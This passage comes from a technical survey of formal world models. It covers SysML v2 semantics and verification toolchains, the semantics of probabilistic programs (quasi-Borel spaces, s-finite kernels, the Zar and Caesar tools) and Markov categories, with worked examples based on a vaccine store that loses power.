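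Some tanks in the narrowed range still fail the requirement. For example, a tank 82.6 cm high with sides of 1.0 m holds only 826 litres. SysMD excludes only the heights that can never work, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every combination that fails. For the store, an engineer would use the solver to look for a power cut that breaks the earlier 1.5-hour guarantee, and the guarantee would be proved if the solver showed that none exists.

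Model checkers, which explore all the states a model can reach, handle the fourth kind of mistake. Molnár and colleagues give the example of a light switch with two true-or-false variables, isOn and isOff, and a requirement that exactly one of them is true at any time. Both start false, and only entering or leaving the "on" state changes them, so the requirement fails before anyone touches the switch. This mistake is easy to miss when reading the model.

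### What the logic defines

Ed Seidewitz, who co-led the team that wrote the standard, describes KerML's semantics as "specified as first-order logic" in a statement that the software company LieberLieber reproduces. First-order logic is the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there exists", so this would be a good starting point for a prover. However, the claim applies directly only to the Core layer, the second of KerML's three layers, which defines types and their relationships by logical axioms. The Root layer beneath it gives the syntax a structure of elements and relationships. The Kernel layer above it adds concepts such as behaviours and connectors through a library written in KerML itself, and SysML adds more libraries on top.

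sim4edu's *Chapter 8. Semantics* sets out the Core's definition. An interpretation of a model consists of ⟨Δ, P, S, I⟩. The universe Δ contains everything the model could be about. P is a set of markers, S contains sequences of things with markers between them, and I assigns a subset of S to each name in the model. Take two stores, s₁ and s₂, with cooling units c₁ and c₂. The line "part unit : CoolingUnit" in the listing then gives

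I(unit) = {(s₁, p₁, c₁), (s₂, p₂, c₂)}

I(CoolingUnit) = {(c₁), (c₂), (s₁, p₁, c₁), (s₂, p₂, c₂)}.

The line requires I(unit) to be a subset of I(CoolingUnit), and the same subset rule applies to every kind of specialization. The markers let a model order values or count the same value twice. sim4edu argues that this definition is less intuitive than standard logic, in which CoolingUnit would mean the set {c₁, c₂}, and proposes a simpler semantics for models that don't need the added complexity.

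Behaviour works the same way. A run of the cooling unit belongs to the universe, and the model classifies it as permitted or not. According to sim4edu, Conrad Bock, one of KerML's main authors, sees the purpose as checking whether a completed run conforms to the model. Given a log from last night's power cut, a program could in principle decide whether the unit behaved as the model allows. But a model checker has to generate the runs itself, which requires a starting state and a rule for each next step.

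Even without an execution rule, one can prove things about every acceptable trajectory, as with Modelica's equations. A more serious objection from sim4edu is that KerML 1.0 doesn't define satisfaction, the relation between an interpretation and the formulas that are true in it. Without that relation, the standard doesn't define what it means for a model to imply the 8 °C limit.

### What the translations had to add

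The standard does not fix the meaning of a whole SysML model, so translators have to supply some of it when they convert a model into another tool's notation. *Combining SysML V2 and BIP to Model and Verify CPS Interactions*, a 2025 conference paper by Khelifati, Hammad and Boukala-Ioualalen, translates ports, parts, states and connections into BIP, a framework for verifying how components interact. Its case study is a swarm of drones that have to coordinate their manoeuvres. The analysis found deadlocks, in which components wait for each other indefinitely, and the researchers resolved them.

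Khelifati and colleagues had to decide what a connection does when the system runs. In a rendezvous, all the connected components act together or none does. In a broadcast, the sender acts and whichever receivers are ready take part. If the store's alarm is connected to the manager's pager, the alarm can't sound while the pager is off under the rendezvous rule, but it can under the broadcast rule. The "connect" statement in the listing doesn't specify which rule applies, so two translators could reach opposite conclusions from the same text. Khelifati and colleagues marked the difference with their own convention and did the translation by hand.

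Kausch, Pfeiffer and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University translate SysML v2 automatically into the theorem prover Isabelle. Their translation covers part, requirement and state definitions, and they demonstrate it on the Pilot Flying System, an avionics example adapted from NASA and Rockwell Collins. The semantics come from FOCUS, a mathematical framework in which components process streams of messages. In another avionics case study, the group proved a liveness property, which states that a required event eventually happens. A proof is especially useful for such a property because no finite test can refute it, since the event might still happen later. The group evaluated the approach further in *Enhancing System Model Quality*, published in an aerospace journal in 2025.

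HAMR, a toolchain from Kansas State University, turns SysML v2 models into running software. *Strong partitioning using the verified seL4 microkernel and formal methods-integrated model-based development* (Hatcliff, Robby and Belt, 2025) describes deploying components on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. HAMR takes its execution rules from AADL, an older architecture language for embedded systems. BIP, FOCUS and AADL each define how models execute, which SysML v2 leaves open. The claim that SysML v2 has formal semantics is therefore accurate for its core, but too strong for a model with interacting behaviours like the store's.

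SysML v2 also lacks rules for combining requirements, as *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* notes. The paper applies operations from the theory of contracts instead. It also warns against treating a specialized requirement as a stronger one. Suppose a buyer specializes StaysCold by adding the assumption that the outside air is at most 15 °C. A store can meet the specialized requirement and still fail the original on a 25 °C day.

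### Keeping the proof with the engineering model

Proponents accept that the translations are incomplete, but argue that formal verification needs a model that engineers will maintain for other reasons. A separate model of the store, written for a prover, may be correct at first but wrong a year later, after someone changes the insulation. Kausch, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) also say in *Towards Verifiability-Aware Variability Modeling using SysML v2 for Security- and Safety-Critical Avionics* that high skill requirements and uncertain success often limit the adoption of formal methods. An automatic translation could let engineers use a prover without rewriting their model in its language.

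Molnár and colleagues propose storing each verification task in the SysML model as a verification case, with the requirement it concerns. When someone changes the model, an automated process would send the tasks to the right tools and store the results beside them. If a tool finds a run that breaks a requirement, the run would also become part of the model, where an engineer could inspect it. The store's manager would then learn that a new wall had invalidated the proof about 1.5-hour cuts.

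Parts of this already work. *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models* (Marley and Ji, 2026) describes a process that runs test cases from a SysML model against specialist engineering models and returns the results to the SysML model. The paper demonstrates the process in two independent toolchains, both using SysML v1. For v2, *SAWS²*, from the Italian research institute FBK, connects a fragment of the language to a model checker and to tools for contracts and fault analysis. MontiCore, a modelling toolkit, checks whether models are well formed, and its Isabelle connection is listed as "coming soon".

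Some evidence supports the proponents' expectation that engineers will maintain SysML v2 models. Siemens, IBM, Dassault Systèmes and other vendors announced products or support when OMG adopted the standard. CIMdata's *MBSE Data Interoperability Specification Report* (2025) describes a year-long evaluation by aerospace and defence companies, which wanted a better way to exchange models with their suppliers. This is evidence of interest in using the language for communication, but it gives little indication of how many of these companies will use it for proofs.

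A world model that includes physical effects would also have to connect the temperature attribute in the SysML listing to the variable store.p.T in the Modelica model. An engineer can see from a link between them that they stand for the same quantity, but a proof requires rules that make them equal at every moment, including when the cooling unit changes state. The toolchains described here mostly verify discrete behaviour and software, so someone would still have to supply those rules for a safety proof of the store.

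## Probabilistic programs as world models

A Modelica simulation of the vaccine store needs a definite length for each power cut, but a probabilistic program can draw the length at random. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also sample values from a distribution and condition on data. Conditioning changes how likely each of the program's possible runs is.

The main argument for writing world models as probabilistic programs is that they can express many kinds of model. A Bayesian network is a probabilistic program without loops, and a Markov chain is a loop with a random step. A simulator with uncertain parameters is a program that draws the parameters and then solves the equations. A modeller can write all three in one notation and combine them in one model. Each component is a function, with its arguments and results as its interface, and one component joins another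 by calling it. Probabilistic programming also separates modelling from inference, as Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (2022) point out in *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning*. The modeller describes the system, and an inference engine calculates the posterior distribution, which is the distribution given the data.

The best-known languages make different trade-offs. Church, from 2008, adds random choice to a dialect of Lisp and allows almost any program as a model. Stan, which many statisticians use, allows only continuous unknowns so its algorithms can use gradients. Pyro builds on the machine-learning library PyTorch, so its models can contain neural networks. Gen, from MIT, lets the user program the inference algorithm as well as the model. Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, who both worked on Church, have argued that human knowledge of the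 world resembles a probabilistic program, which people run to imagine what might happen and condition on what they see.

### The vaccine store with random power cuts

Suppose power cuts have exponentially distributed lengths, but the manager doesn't know whether their mean is half an hour or one hour and considers the two equally likely. The log contains one cut, which lasted two hours. In Python-like notation, the model is:

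```
def peak(cut, outside=25):            # highest temperature reached, °C
    return outside - (outside - 5)*exp(-0.1*cut)

def power_cut(mean):                  # length in hours
    return sample(exponential(mean))

mean = sample(one_of(0.5, 1.0))
observe(2.0, exponential(mean))       # the cut in the log
return peak(power_cut(mean)) > 8      # does the next cut breach the limit?
```

In the model, the store is always back at 5 °C when the next cut starts. To allow for hot days, the modeller would only have to pass a random outside temperature to "peak".

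A cut with a mean duration of m hours lasts longer than t hours with probability e^(−t/m), and the store breaches its limit after t = −10 ln 0.85 ≈ 1.63 hours. The chance of a breach is therefore 0.85^(10/m), which is about 0.039 for the shorter mean and 0.197 for the longer one. Without the "observe" line, the overall chance of a breach is the average of the two, about 0.118.

The logged cut changes the probability of each mean. An exponential distribution with mean m has density (1/m)e^(−t/m) at length t. Bayes' rule multiplies each mean's prior probability by the density at two hours, then rescales the products to sum to 1.

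| Mean cut | Prior | Density at 2 hours | Product | Posterior | Breach chance per cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 0.5 | 2e^(−4) ≈ 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.21 | 0.039 |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.79 | 0.197 |

The breach chance for the next cut is now 0.21 × 0.039 + 0.79 × 0.197 ≈ 0.16.

If the log had recorded only "more than two hours", the weights would be the probabilities e^(−4) and e^(−2) instead of the densities. The longer mean would then have a posterior probability of 0.88, and the breach chance would be about 0.18. A modeller who confuses the two kinds of record can still write a valid program, but its forecast will be wrong.

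### Programs as kernels

A proof about such a program needs a semantics, which usually interprets the program as a kernel. A kernel is a function k that takes an input x and a set A of possible outputs and returns k(x, A), the probability that the output lies in A. Here "power_cut" is a kernel from means to lengths. An ordinary function such as "peak" is a kernel that puts all the probability on one output for each input.

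To run k and then l, one averages over the value y passed between them:

(k ; l)(x, A) = ∫ l(y, A) k(x, dy).

For the store, l(y, breach) is 1 if y exceeds 1.63 hours and 0 otherwise, so the integral gives the same 0.039 and 0.197. The semantics is compositional because the kernels of the parts determine the kernel of the whole. Markov categories treat this algebra of kernels abstractly.

Dexter Kozen introduced a closely related semantics in a 1979 conference paper, with a journal version in 1981. In his version, a program transforms one distribution over its variables into another (Ho, Wu and Raad, 2026, *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*). For example, if the two means are equally likely, the store program without its "observe" line produces a 0.118 chance of a breach. A second tradition treats a program as the distribution of its result.

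### Random functions

So far every random value is a number. But the outside temperature over a day is a curve, so uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature is a distribution over functions. A modeller may also want a component that takes another component as its argument, such as a function that accepts any model of power cuts and returns the chance of a breach.

Standard probability theory has trouble with languages that allow random functions. It assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called events, and works with measurable functions, for which the inputs that lead to any given event themselves form an event. Random functions require a collection of events on the set of all measurable functions from the real line to itself. Function application, the map (f, x) ↦ f(x), must also be measurable for programs to make sense. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no choice of events on this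 set makes application measurable.

Function application is not measurable because there is no countable limit on how complicated events can be. Events on the real line are built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and for any countable limit on the number of rounds, some event needs more. If application were measurable, the pairs (f, x) with f(x) = 1 would form an event, which could be built from countably many simple pieces. That construction would set one countable limit on the complexity of the sets {x : f(x) = 1} for every f. But every event on the line is such a set for some f, so no such limit can exist.

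Probabilists often avoid the problem by considering only well-behaved functions, such as continuous ones. This restriction is awkward for a programming language, because users can write discontinuous functions and the language joins components by applying functions.

Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017), in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, solved it by changing the starting point. Instead of choosing the events first, they choose which functions count as random elements. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of functions from the real line to X, where the real number acts as the source of randomness. Ahman, Kammar and Møgelberg, in *A Convenient Fibration for Dependently-Typed Probability Theory*, state the three rules that the collection must satisfy:

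- It contains every constant function.
- If it contains α, and φ is a measurable function from the line to itself, it contains "φ, then α".
- If one cuts the line into countably many events and uses a different member of the collection on each, it contains the result.

A map from X to Y is acceptable if it turns every random element of X into a random element of Y. The acceptable maps from X to Y form a quasi-Borel space. For example, a family of temperature curves indexed by a real number r is a random element of such a space if the temperature depends measurably on r and time together. Function application is also an acceptable map, whereas Aumann showed that the same is impossible for measurable spaces.

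*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that probability theory is the same in both settings for standard Borel spaces, the well-behaved class that includes the real line, so the store's 0.16 is unchanged. Language designers still use quasi-Borel spaces. *GradInf* (2026), which treats gradient estimation as inference, and *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026) both use them to define the semantics of their languages. However, *Extensional Denotational Semantics of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs, Beyond the Discrete Case* (2021) points out that the quasi-Borel model ignores computability, since it includes measurable functions that no program could compute.

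### Weights and s-finite kernels

The "observe" line doesn't fit the definition of a kernel as a table of probabilities. It multiplies the weight of a run by a density, and the weights of all runs need not sum to 1. In the table above they sum to 0.018 + 0.068 = 0.086, and the inference engine divides by this total at the end. Densities can also exceed 1, so the total may be infinite.

An s-finite kernel is a sum of countably many kernels, each with a bounded total weight. The definition is this broad because an odd but legal program can put infinite weight on a single result. For example, a program might draw a cut length d, in hours, from the exponential distribution with mean 1, then multiply the weight by e^d. This cancels the density e^(−d), so every length gets equal weight. The total is infinite, but the measure is σ-finite, because the range can be divided into countably many pieces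 of finite weight, such as one-hour intervals of weight 1. If the program then discards d and returns "done", that one result has infinite weight and cannot be divided. The measure is no longer σ-finite, but it is still a countable sum of finite measures.

Every operation the language needs turns s-finite kernels into s-finite kernels. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) collects the standard lemmas for scaling, countable sums and composition. Vákár and Ong (2018) write in *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* that Sam Staton argued convincingly that these kernels correspond exactly to the programs that don't pass functions as values.

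They also justify some rearrangements. *The Geometry of Bayesian Programming* (2019) highlights that sampling and weighting commute, so the manager can process the log before or after drawing an unrelated value. Deleting an unused component is riskier. In a program that only samples, an unused draw has no effect, but if a component contains an "observe", its weights affect the rest of the model even when nothing uses its output. For example, removing the "observe" line from the store program changes the answer from 0.16 to 0.118, even though that line returns nothing.

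Conditioning on an exact observation takes more care, because an event such as a cut of exactly two hours has probability zero. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) constructs explicit posterior distributions for such cases, which sampling algorithms can use directly. The construction relies on a σ-finite reference measure for the observations, because densities are hard to compute relative to a measure that is only s-finite.

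### ARIA's investment in quasi-Borel spaces

Ohad Kammar, who co-invented quasi-Borel spaces, leads a project on the "core representation underlying safeguarded AI" in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The programme also funds Staton's work on categorical probability and a project by Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard on types for analysing probabilistic programs quantitatively.

The 2026 paper by Ahman, Kammar and Møgelberg, which the programme partly supported, extends quasi-Borel spaces to dependent types, in which the type of one value can depend on another value. The type of "quantities with a finite average", for instance, depends on the probability distribution that defines the average. The main theorem concerns conditional expectation. Let f be a quantity of interest and H a measurement. The conditional expectation of f given H is a function g of the measured value such that, for test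 functions φ,

∫ f · (φ ∘ H) dμ = ∫ g · φ dμ_H,

where μ is the distribution of the whole system and μ_H that of the measurement.

For the store, f is 1 if the next cut causes a breach and 0 otherwise, and H is the length of the logged cut. Bayes' rule gives the longer mean a posterior probability of 1/(1 + 2e^(−x)) after a cut of x hours. The function g is therefore

g(x) = (0.197 + 0.039 × 2e^(−x)) / (1 + 2e^(−x)),

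which rises from 0.09 for a very short logged cut towards 0.197 for a very long one, with g(2) ≈ 0.16.

Ahman and colleagues prove that, when the space of measured values is reasonably simple, g depends measurably on μ, f and H. The dependence on H cannot be stated in classical measure theory, which has no space of measurements. Because of this dependence, a model can treat the choice of instrument as another variable, for example when the manager compares a logger that records exact lengths with one that records only whether the alarm sounded.

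This is mathematics on paper, as is a second ARIA-funded paper, *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (Kammar and Pretnar, 2026), which is about symmetry rather than probability. If a proof covers the case where the first of two identical stores fails, the paper's construction derives the other case by swapping the stores. Kammar and Pretnar experimented with implementations, but they returned to the mathematics at each obstacle and leave a proper implementation to future work.

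### Conditioning that no algorithm can do

A measurable function need not be computable. *Noncomputable Conditional Distributions* (2011) and the longer *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010), both by Ackerman, Freer and Roy, show that conditioning can turn a computable distribution into one that no program can compute. They construct two random numbers that a program can sample to any accuracy, but the distribution of one given the exact value of the other encodes the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop.

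The sampler produces its numbers digit by digit, so it never has to solve the halting problem. Before each digit, it can simulate another program for a few more steps, and change the later digits if that program stops. But the exact conditional distribution depends on whether the program ever stops, so there can be no universal inference algorithm, however slow.

The result doesn't affect the store, where conditioning takes one line of arithmetic. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning is computable in many common settings, including measurements with independent noise whose density is smooth enough. Real thermometers and clocks plausibly have such noise. Even so, a world-modelling language can't allow unrestricted conditioning and also guarantee an answer. Its designers have to restrict the models or accept that inference will sometimes fail.

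### Small errors and rare evidence

Computability is also a weak guarantee, since most inference engines only approximate. A standard measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Without conditioning, these errors at most add when components are composed, so if each of ten components is within 0.001 of the correct distribution for every input, the whole model is within 0.01.

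Conditioning breaks this rule because it divides by the probability of the evidence. Suppose the component for the longer mean replaces every cut over four hours with one of exactly four hours. This affects 1.8% of its cuts, so the component's error is about 0.018, and the whole model's error is half that. Now the manager logs a cut of more than four hours. In the exact model, the longer mean gets probability 0.98, and the breach chance for the next cut is 0.19. In the approximate model, the longer mean can't produce such a cut, so its probability drops to 0 and the breach chance to 0.039. In general, an error of ε before conditioning on an event E can grow to ε/P(E), which here is 0.0092/0.0093, or about 0.98. A safety argument therefore needs a lower bound on the probability of the evidence as well as a bound on the components' errors.

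*Borel Kernels and their Approximation, Categorically* (2018) proves that one can approximate a program's exact meaning arbitrarily well for any given query, but leaves open whether stronger kinds of convergence hold. *Approximations in Probabilistic Programs* (2019) goes further and studies rates of convergence. Engineers often use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a random walk through the program's possible runs. Bagnall and colleagues warn that this walk can appear to have settled on the right distribution when it hasn't.

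### Zar: samplers with a proof

Bagnall and colleagues built Zar to remove errors of this kind for one class of programs. These programs may contain unbounded loops and condition on data, but they must terminate with probability 1 and use only discrete distributions with rational probabilities. Zar compiles such a program into a sampler that needs only fair coin flips. For example, a choice with probability 2/3 can use two flips, where two of the four outcomes count as "yes", one counts as "no", and the last means "flip again". The compiler's correctness proof, checked in the proof assistant Coq, shows that given uniformly random bits, the share of samples with any property converges to the probability prescribed by the source program's semantics.

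The store's exponential distribution is continuous, so it first has to be made discrete. In the discrete version, the power returns in each minute with probability 1/30 or 1/60. A cut breaches the limit if it lasts at least 98 minutes, which has probability (29/30)^97 ≈ 0.037 or (59/60)^97 ≈ 0.196. After a logged cut of 120 minutes, the probability of a breach is still about 0.16.

Zar's samples are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share in 10,000 samples has a more than 99.9% chance of lying within 0.02 of the true probability. This is strong evidence for the 0.16, but not a proof. Zar also gives no guarantee about running time, which matters when the evidence is rare, because a sampler that discards runs inconsistent with the data may have to discard a great many. The proof covers only the compiler, so any mistake in the store model would remain in the compiled sampler.

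### Caesar: bounds on expected values

Caesar proves properties of the model itself. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool after five years of development. The user writes a program and a claimed upper or lower bound on an expected value. This covers probabilities, since the probability of a breach is the expected value of a variable that is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise.

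The method works backwards from the end of the program. Write wp(c, f) for the expected value of f after running c. Then

wp(c₁ ; c₂, f) = wp(c₁, wp(c₂, f)),

and if a program runs c₁ with probability p and c₂ otherwise, its value is p · wp(c₁, f) + (1 − p) · wp(c₂, f). These rules let Caesar treat each statement separately.

Loops need a guess from the user. Take the cut with a chance of 1/60 per minute, and let n be the number of minutes so far. While the power is off and n is below 97, claim that the chance of eventually reaching 98 minutes is at most

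I(n) = (59/60)^(97 − n),

and at most 1 from minute 97 onwards. To check the claim, run the loop once. With probability 1/60 the power returns in time and the store is safe. With probability 59/60 the loop continues, and the claim for n + 1 applies. The result is (59/60) × (59/60)^(96 − n), which equals I(n). A claim that survives one step in this way bounds the whole loop, a rule called Park induction. At n = 0 it gives 0.196 for cuts of any possible length, without simulating one.

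Caesar turns such checks into formulas for Z3, an automated solver. Caesar accepts programs with infinitely many states, discrete random choices, and choices with no assigned probabilities. Schröer and colleagues report using it to prove a bound on the failure probability of a protocol that resends lost packets over a noisy channel. The bound holds for any number of packets and attempts. They also report a proof for Rabin's randomized mutual exclusion protocol. Caesar can also calculate expected values with a probabilistic model checker.

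Some proof rules give an upper bound on the true value and others a lower bound. For instance, running the store's loop for only 200 minutes misses some breaches, so the result is a lower bound, which can refute a claim that breaches are rare but cannot prove it. Caesar warns users who combine rules unsoundly. Its answers still depend on Caesar's translation and Z3 being correct, whereas Zar's proof depends on Coq and a few added axioms.

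### Towards continuous distributions

Continuous distributions are the main gap in both tools. In 2025, Batz, Katoen and colleagues showed how to encode them in Caesar with Riemann sums, which bound an integral by adding up strips. They used this encoding to bound the expected value of a continuously distributed variable. Schröer and colleagues still expect difficulties in machine learning, where programs rely heavily on continuous distributions, and plan to build a library of these distributions.

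Other work addresses the same gap by formalizing semantics in proof assistants. Affeldt, Cohen and Saito (2025) used s-finite kernels to formalize probabilistic programs in Rocq (formerly Coq), but without unbounded loops. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) covers conditioning, but only for distributions with finitely many outcomes.

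Ho and colleagues offer a logic for programs that combine continuous draws with functions as values. *Formal verification of higher-order probabilistic programs* (2018) had already used quasi-Borel spaces to reason about such programs. The new logic adds rules for independence, the basic one being that a fresh draw is independent of earlier independent draws. With a known mean of one hour, two stores on separate grids both breach their limits with probability 0.197² ≈ 0.039 when each has a power cut. If they share a grid, and so a single cut, the probability is 0.197. The programs for the two cases differ only in whether "power_cut" runs twice or runs once and passes its result to both stores. Ho and colleagues prove their rules valid in the semantics, but no tool yet applies them automatically.

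## Markov categories and string diagrams for probability

Random processes compose by the same rules whether they act on finite tables, real numbers or quasi-Borel spaces. A Markov category is defined by these rules alone, including those for copying and discarding values. The case for writing world models this way is that a proof using only these rules still holds when a modeller changes the underlying probability theory from one of these settings to another.

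Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, compares working directly from measure theory to programming a computer in machine code. His alternative resembles Euclid's geometry, which starts from axioms about points and lines instead of calculations with coordinates. The axioms build on earlier versions by Peter Golubtsov and by Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs. They also apply outside probability, for example to multivalued functions, which are relations that permit at least one output for every input. (Graded Markov categories are one attempt to combine such relations with probabilities.)

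Someone still has to prove that ordinary probability satisfies the axioms, and Fritz acknowledges that some of the difficulty moves into that proof. He also expects details of the definitions to change.

### Copying and discarding

A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category in which every object X has a morphism copy: X → X ⊗ X and a morphism del: X → I. Here I stands for no wires at all. These morphisms obey the following laws:

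- Copying a value and discarding either copy changes nothing.
- Swapping the two copies changes nothing.
- To get three copies, one may copy either of the first two again.
- Copying or discarding a pair means copying or discarding each member.
- For every morphism f, f ; del = del.

By the last law, running a process and ignoring its result is the same as not running it.

Finite stochastic matrices are the simplest model of these laws. An object is a finite set, and a morphism f: X → Y is a table of probabilities f(y|x) that sum to 1 for each x. Composition is the rule for kernels with a sum in place of the integral:

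(f ; g)(z|x) = Σ_y g(z|y) f(y|x).

The parallel product multiplies probabilities, and copy sends x to the pair (x, x) with probability 1. A distribution is a morphism from I, because it takes no input.

For the vaccine store, let q: I → {good, poor} give the quality of the grid, with equal odds. A good grid has the shorter mean cut from the previous section, and a poor grid has the longer one. Let b be the morphism from the grid's quality to whether the next cut causes a breach, with probability 0.039 for a good grid and 0.197 for a poor one. The composite q ; b then gives the overall probability of a breach, 0.118.

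Copying has no counterpart to the last law. A morphism f is deterministic if it commutes with copying:

f ; copy = copy ; (f ⊗ f).

The left side runs f once and copies the result, while the right side copies the input and runs f twice. In the finite model, the chance of getting the pair (y, y) is f(y|x) on the left and f(y|x)² on the right. These are equal only if f(y|x) is 0 or 1, so the deterministic morphisms are exactly the ordinary functions, which excludes the noisy thermometer from the first section.

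Affine maps with Gaussian noise form another Markov category, in which composition needs no sums or integrals over intermediate values. With one variable, a morphism is a triple (M, C, s) that turns x into Mx + s plus noise of variance C. Applying (N, D, t) next gives the composite (NM, N²C + D, Ns + t). If the power is off for an hour and the outside temperature has mean 25 °C and standard deviation 5 °C, the store's equation gives the triple (0.905, 0.226, 2.38). A thermometer whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C is the triple (1, 0.25, 0), and the composite is (0.905, 0.476, 2.38). If the store starts at 5 °C, the reading after an hour has mean 6.9 °C and standard deviation 0.69 °C.

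### Two stores and one unknown grid

Suppose two stores each have a power cut, and the two lengths are independent once the grid quality is fixed. The manager doesn't know the quality. Two diagrams fit this description:

```
one quality, copied to both        a separate quality for each

     ┌── b ── A                    q ── b ── A
q ───●
     └── b ── B                    q ── b ── B
```

The dot is the copy symbol, and A and B record whether each store breaches its limit. The left diagram is q ; copy ; (b ⊗ b), so the chance that both stores breach is the average of the squares:

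½(0.039² + 0.197²) ≈ 0.020.

The right diagram is (q ; b) ⊗ (q ; b), so the chance is the square of the average, 0.118² ≈ 0.014. A third diagram, q ; b ; copy, represents the earlier case in which a single cut hits both stores, which here has a chance of 0.118.

The gap between 0.020 and 0.014 is the variance of the breach probability, (0.197 − 0.039)²/4 ≈ 0.006. A variance can't be negative, so for identical stores, treating a shared cause as two separate ones never overstates the risk of a joint failure.

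Testing each store separately can't reveal the mistake. If we discard B, the law for discarding removes its box b, and the copy with one discarded branch becomes a plain wire. Both diagrams then reduce to q ; b and give the same value, 0.118.

### Conditionals and Bayesian inversion

A joint distribution of two variables has a conditional if one can draw it as a distribution of the first variable, followed by a copy and a box that produces the second variable from one of the copies. In ordinary notation, this is P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x).

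Bayesian inversion draws the same joint distribution in the opposite order. For the store, the inverse of b is a morphism b† from breach outcomes to grid qualities that satisfies

q ; copy ; (id ⊗ b) = (q ; b) ; copy ; (b† ⊗ id).

The left side draws a quality and then an outcome, while the right side draws the outcome first and then a quality given that outcome. Solving for b† shows that the probability of a poor grid is 0.197/(0.197 + 0.039) ≈ 0.84 after a breach and about 0.46 after a cut with no breach. If the two stores share a grid and A has just breached, the chance that B breaches in its next cut is 0.84 × 0.197 + 0.16 × 0.039 ≈ 0.17. If they are on separate grids, that chance stays at 0.118.

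The basic laws don't guarantee that conditionals exist, so Fritz treats their existence as an optional axiom. It holds for finite sets, Gaussian noise and standard Borel spaces, but fails for measurable spaces in general. Conditionals also need not be unique, because they can be defined arbitrarily on outcomes of probability zero. Even when a conditional exists, there may be no program that computes it, as in Ackerman, Freer and Roy's example from the previous section.

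### Reading independence from a diagram

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if we can draw the joint distribution of all three with the third variable copied into two separate boxes, each of which outputs one of the other two. The left diagram of the two stores has this form if it also outputs a third copy of the quality. Once we know the quality, learning of a breach at A gives us no further information about B.

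Statisticians reason about conditional independence using rules called the semigraphoid properties. Fritz proves versions of them for Markov categories without Cho and Jacobs's assumption that conditionals exist. One rule is that if A is independent of the pair (B, C) given Z, then A is independent of B given Z. To prove it, one attaches a discard to C. The box that produced B and C then produces only B, and the diagram keeps its shape.

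Judea Pearl's d-separation criterion identifies the conditional independences that follow from the structure of a network, whatever its probabilities. The usual statement distinguishes several ways arrows can meet along a path, but in a string diagram the criterion becomes a test of connectivity. To check whether A and B are independent given Z, we discard every other output, erase the boxes that only feed discards, and then cut the wires that carry Z. If A and B are now disconnected, they are independent given Z.

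Suppose the two stores have separate grids but share an alarm that sounds if either breaches. Discarding the alarm's output removes the alarm box and splits the diagram into two pieces, so the breaches are independent. But if Z is the alarm signal, cutting its wire leaves the alarm box connected to both stores, and the breaches are no longer independent given Z. When the alarm sounds, the chance that A breached rises to 0.118/(1 − 0.882²) ≈ 0.53. If the manager then learns that B breached, the chance for A drops back to 0.118, because B's breach is enough to set off the alarm.

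### Basu's theorem from the axioms

A theorem of the statistician Debabrata Basu shows how much one can prove with these few laws. Suppose the manager logs two independent power cuts of lengths x₁ and x₂, and their mean m could be any positive number. Is the total x₁ + x₂ independent of the first cut's share, x₁/(x₁ + x₂)?

Let p be the morphism from m to the pair of lengths, s the map from the pair to the total, and a the map from the pair to the share. The theorem needs three facts about them.

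1. The total is sufficient: a box α can redraw the two lengths from the total alone, without using m. In symbols, p ; copy ; (s ⊗ id) = p ; s ; copy ; (id ⊗ α). This is true here because the joint density, (1/m²)e^(−(x₁ + x₂)/m), depends on the lengths only through the total.
2. The share is ancillary, which means that its distribution ψ does not depend on m. In symbols, p ; a = del ; ψ. Changing m only rescales both lengths, which leaves the share alone.
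3. The total is complete: if p ; s ; f = p ; s ; g, then one may replace f by g wherever it acts on a copy of the total.

The proof starts by discarding the first output in the equation for sufficiency, which gives p = p ; s ; α. Therefore

p ; s ; (α ; a) = p ; a = del ; ψ = p ; s ; (del ; ψ).

By completeness, α ; a and del ; ψ are interchangeable on copies of the total. The joint distribution of the total and the share is then

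p ; copy ; (s ⊗ a) = p ; s ; copy ; (id ⊗ (α ; a)) = p ; s ; copy ; (id ⊗ (del ; ψ)) = (p ; s) ⊗ ψ.

The last expression is a parallel product in which ψ has no connection to m or to the total, so the total and the share are independent.

This argument uses only the axioms of a Markov category and does not assume that conditionals exist. Other results need further axioms, such as causality, which Fritz uses to build a category in which processes count as equal when they differ only on outcomes of probability zero.

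The diagrams don't prove the three facts about power cuts, however. Completeness in particular takes real analysis to prove, and it depends on m ranging over all positive numbers. If m can only be 0.5 or 1, the total is not complete and the theorem doesn't apply, even though the independence still holds.

### A complete set of laws for finite programs

Diagrams like these can be rewritten by replacing a small part with an equal part. A set of rewriting laws is sound if every replacement preserves the diagram's meaning. It is complete if any two diagrams with the same meaning can be turned into each other by a sequence of replacements. If the laws are incomplete, two components may be equivalent without any way to prove it by rewriting.

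Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming*, found laws that are both sound and complete for a small language. Its programs work with true-or-false values, flip biased coins, branch with "if", name intermediate results and condition with "observe". They may call functions but contain no recursion or loops. With "poor" standing for a poor grid, the two stores fit into this language:

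```
let poor = flip 0.5 in
let a = if poor then flip 0.197 else flip 0.039 in
let _ = observe a in
if poor then flip 0.197 else flip 0.039
```

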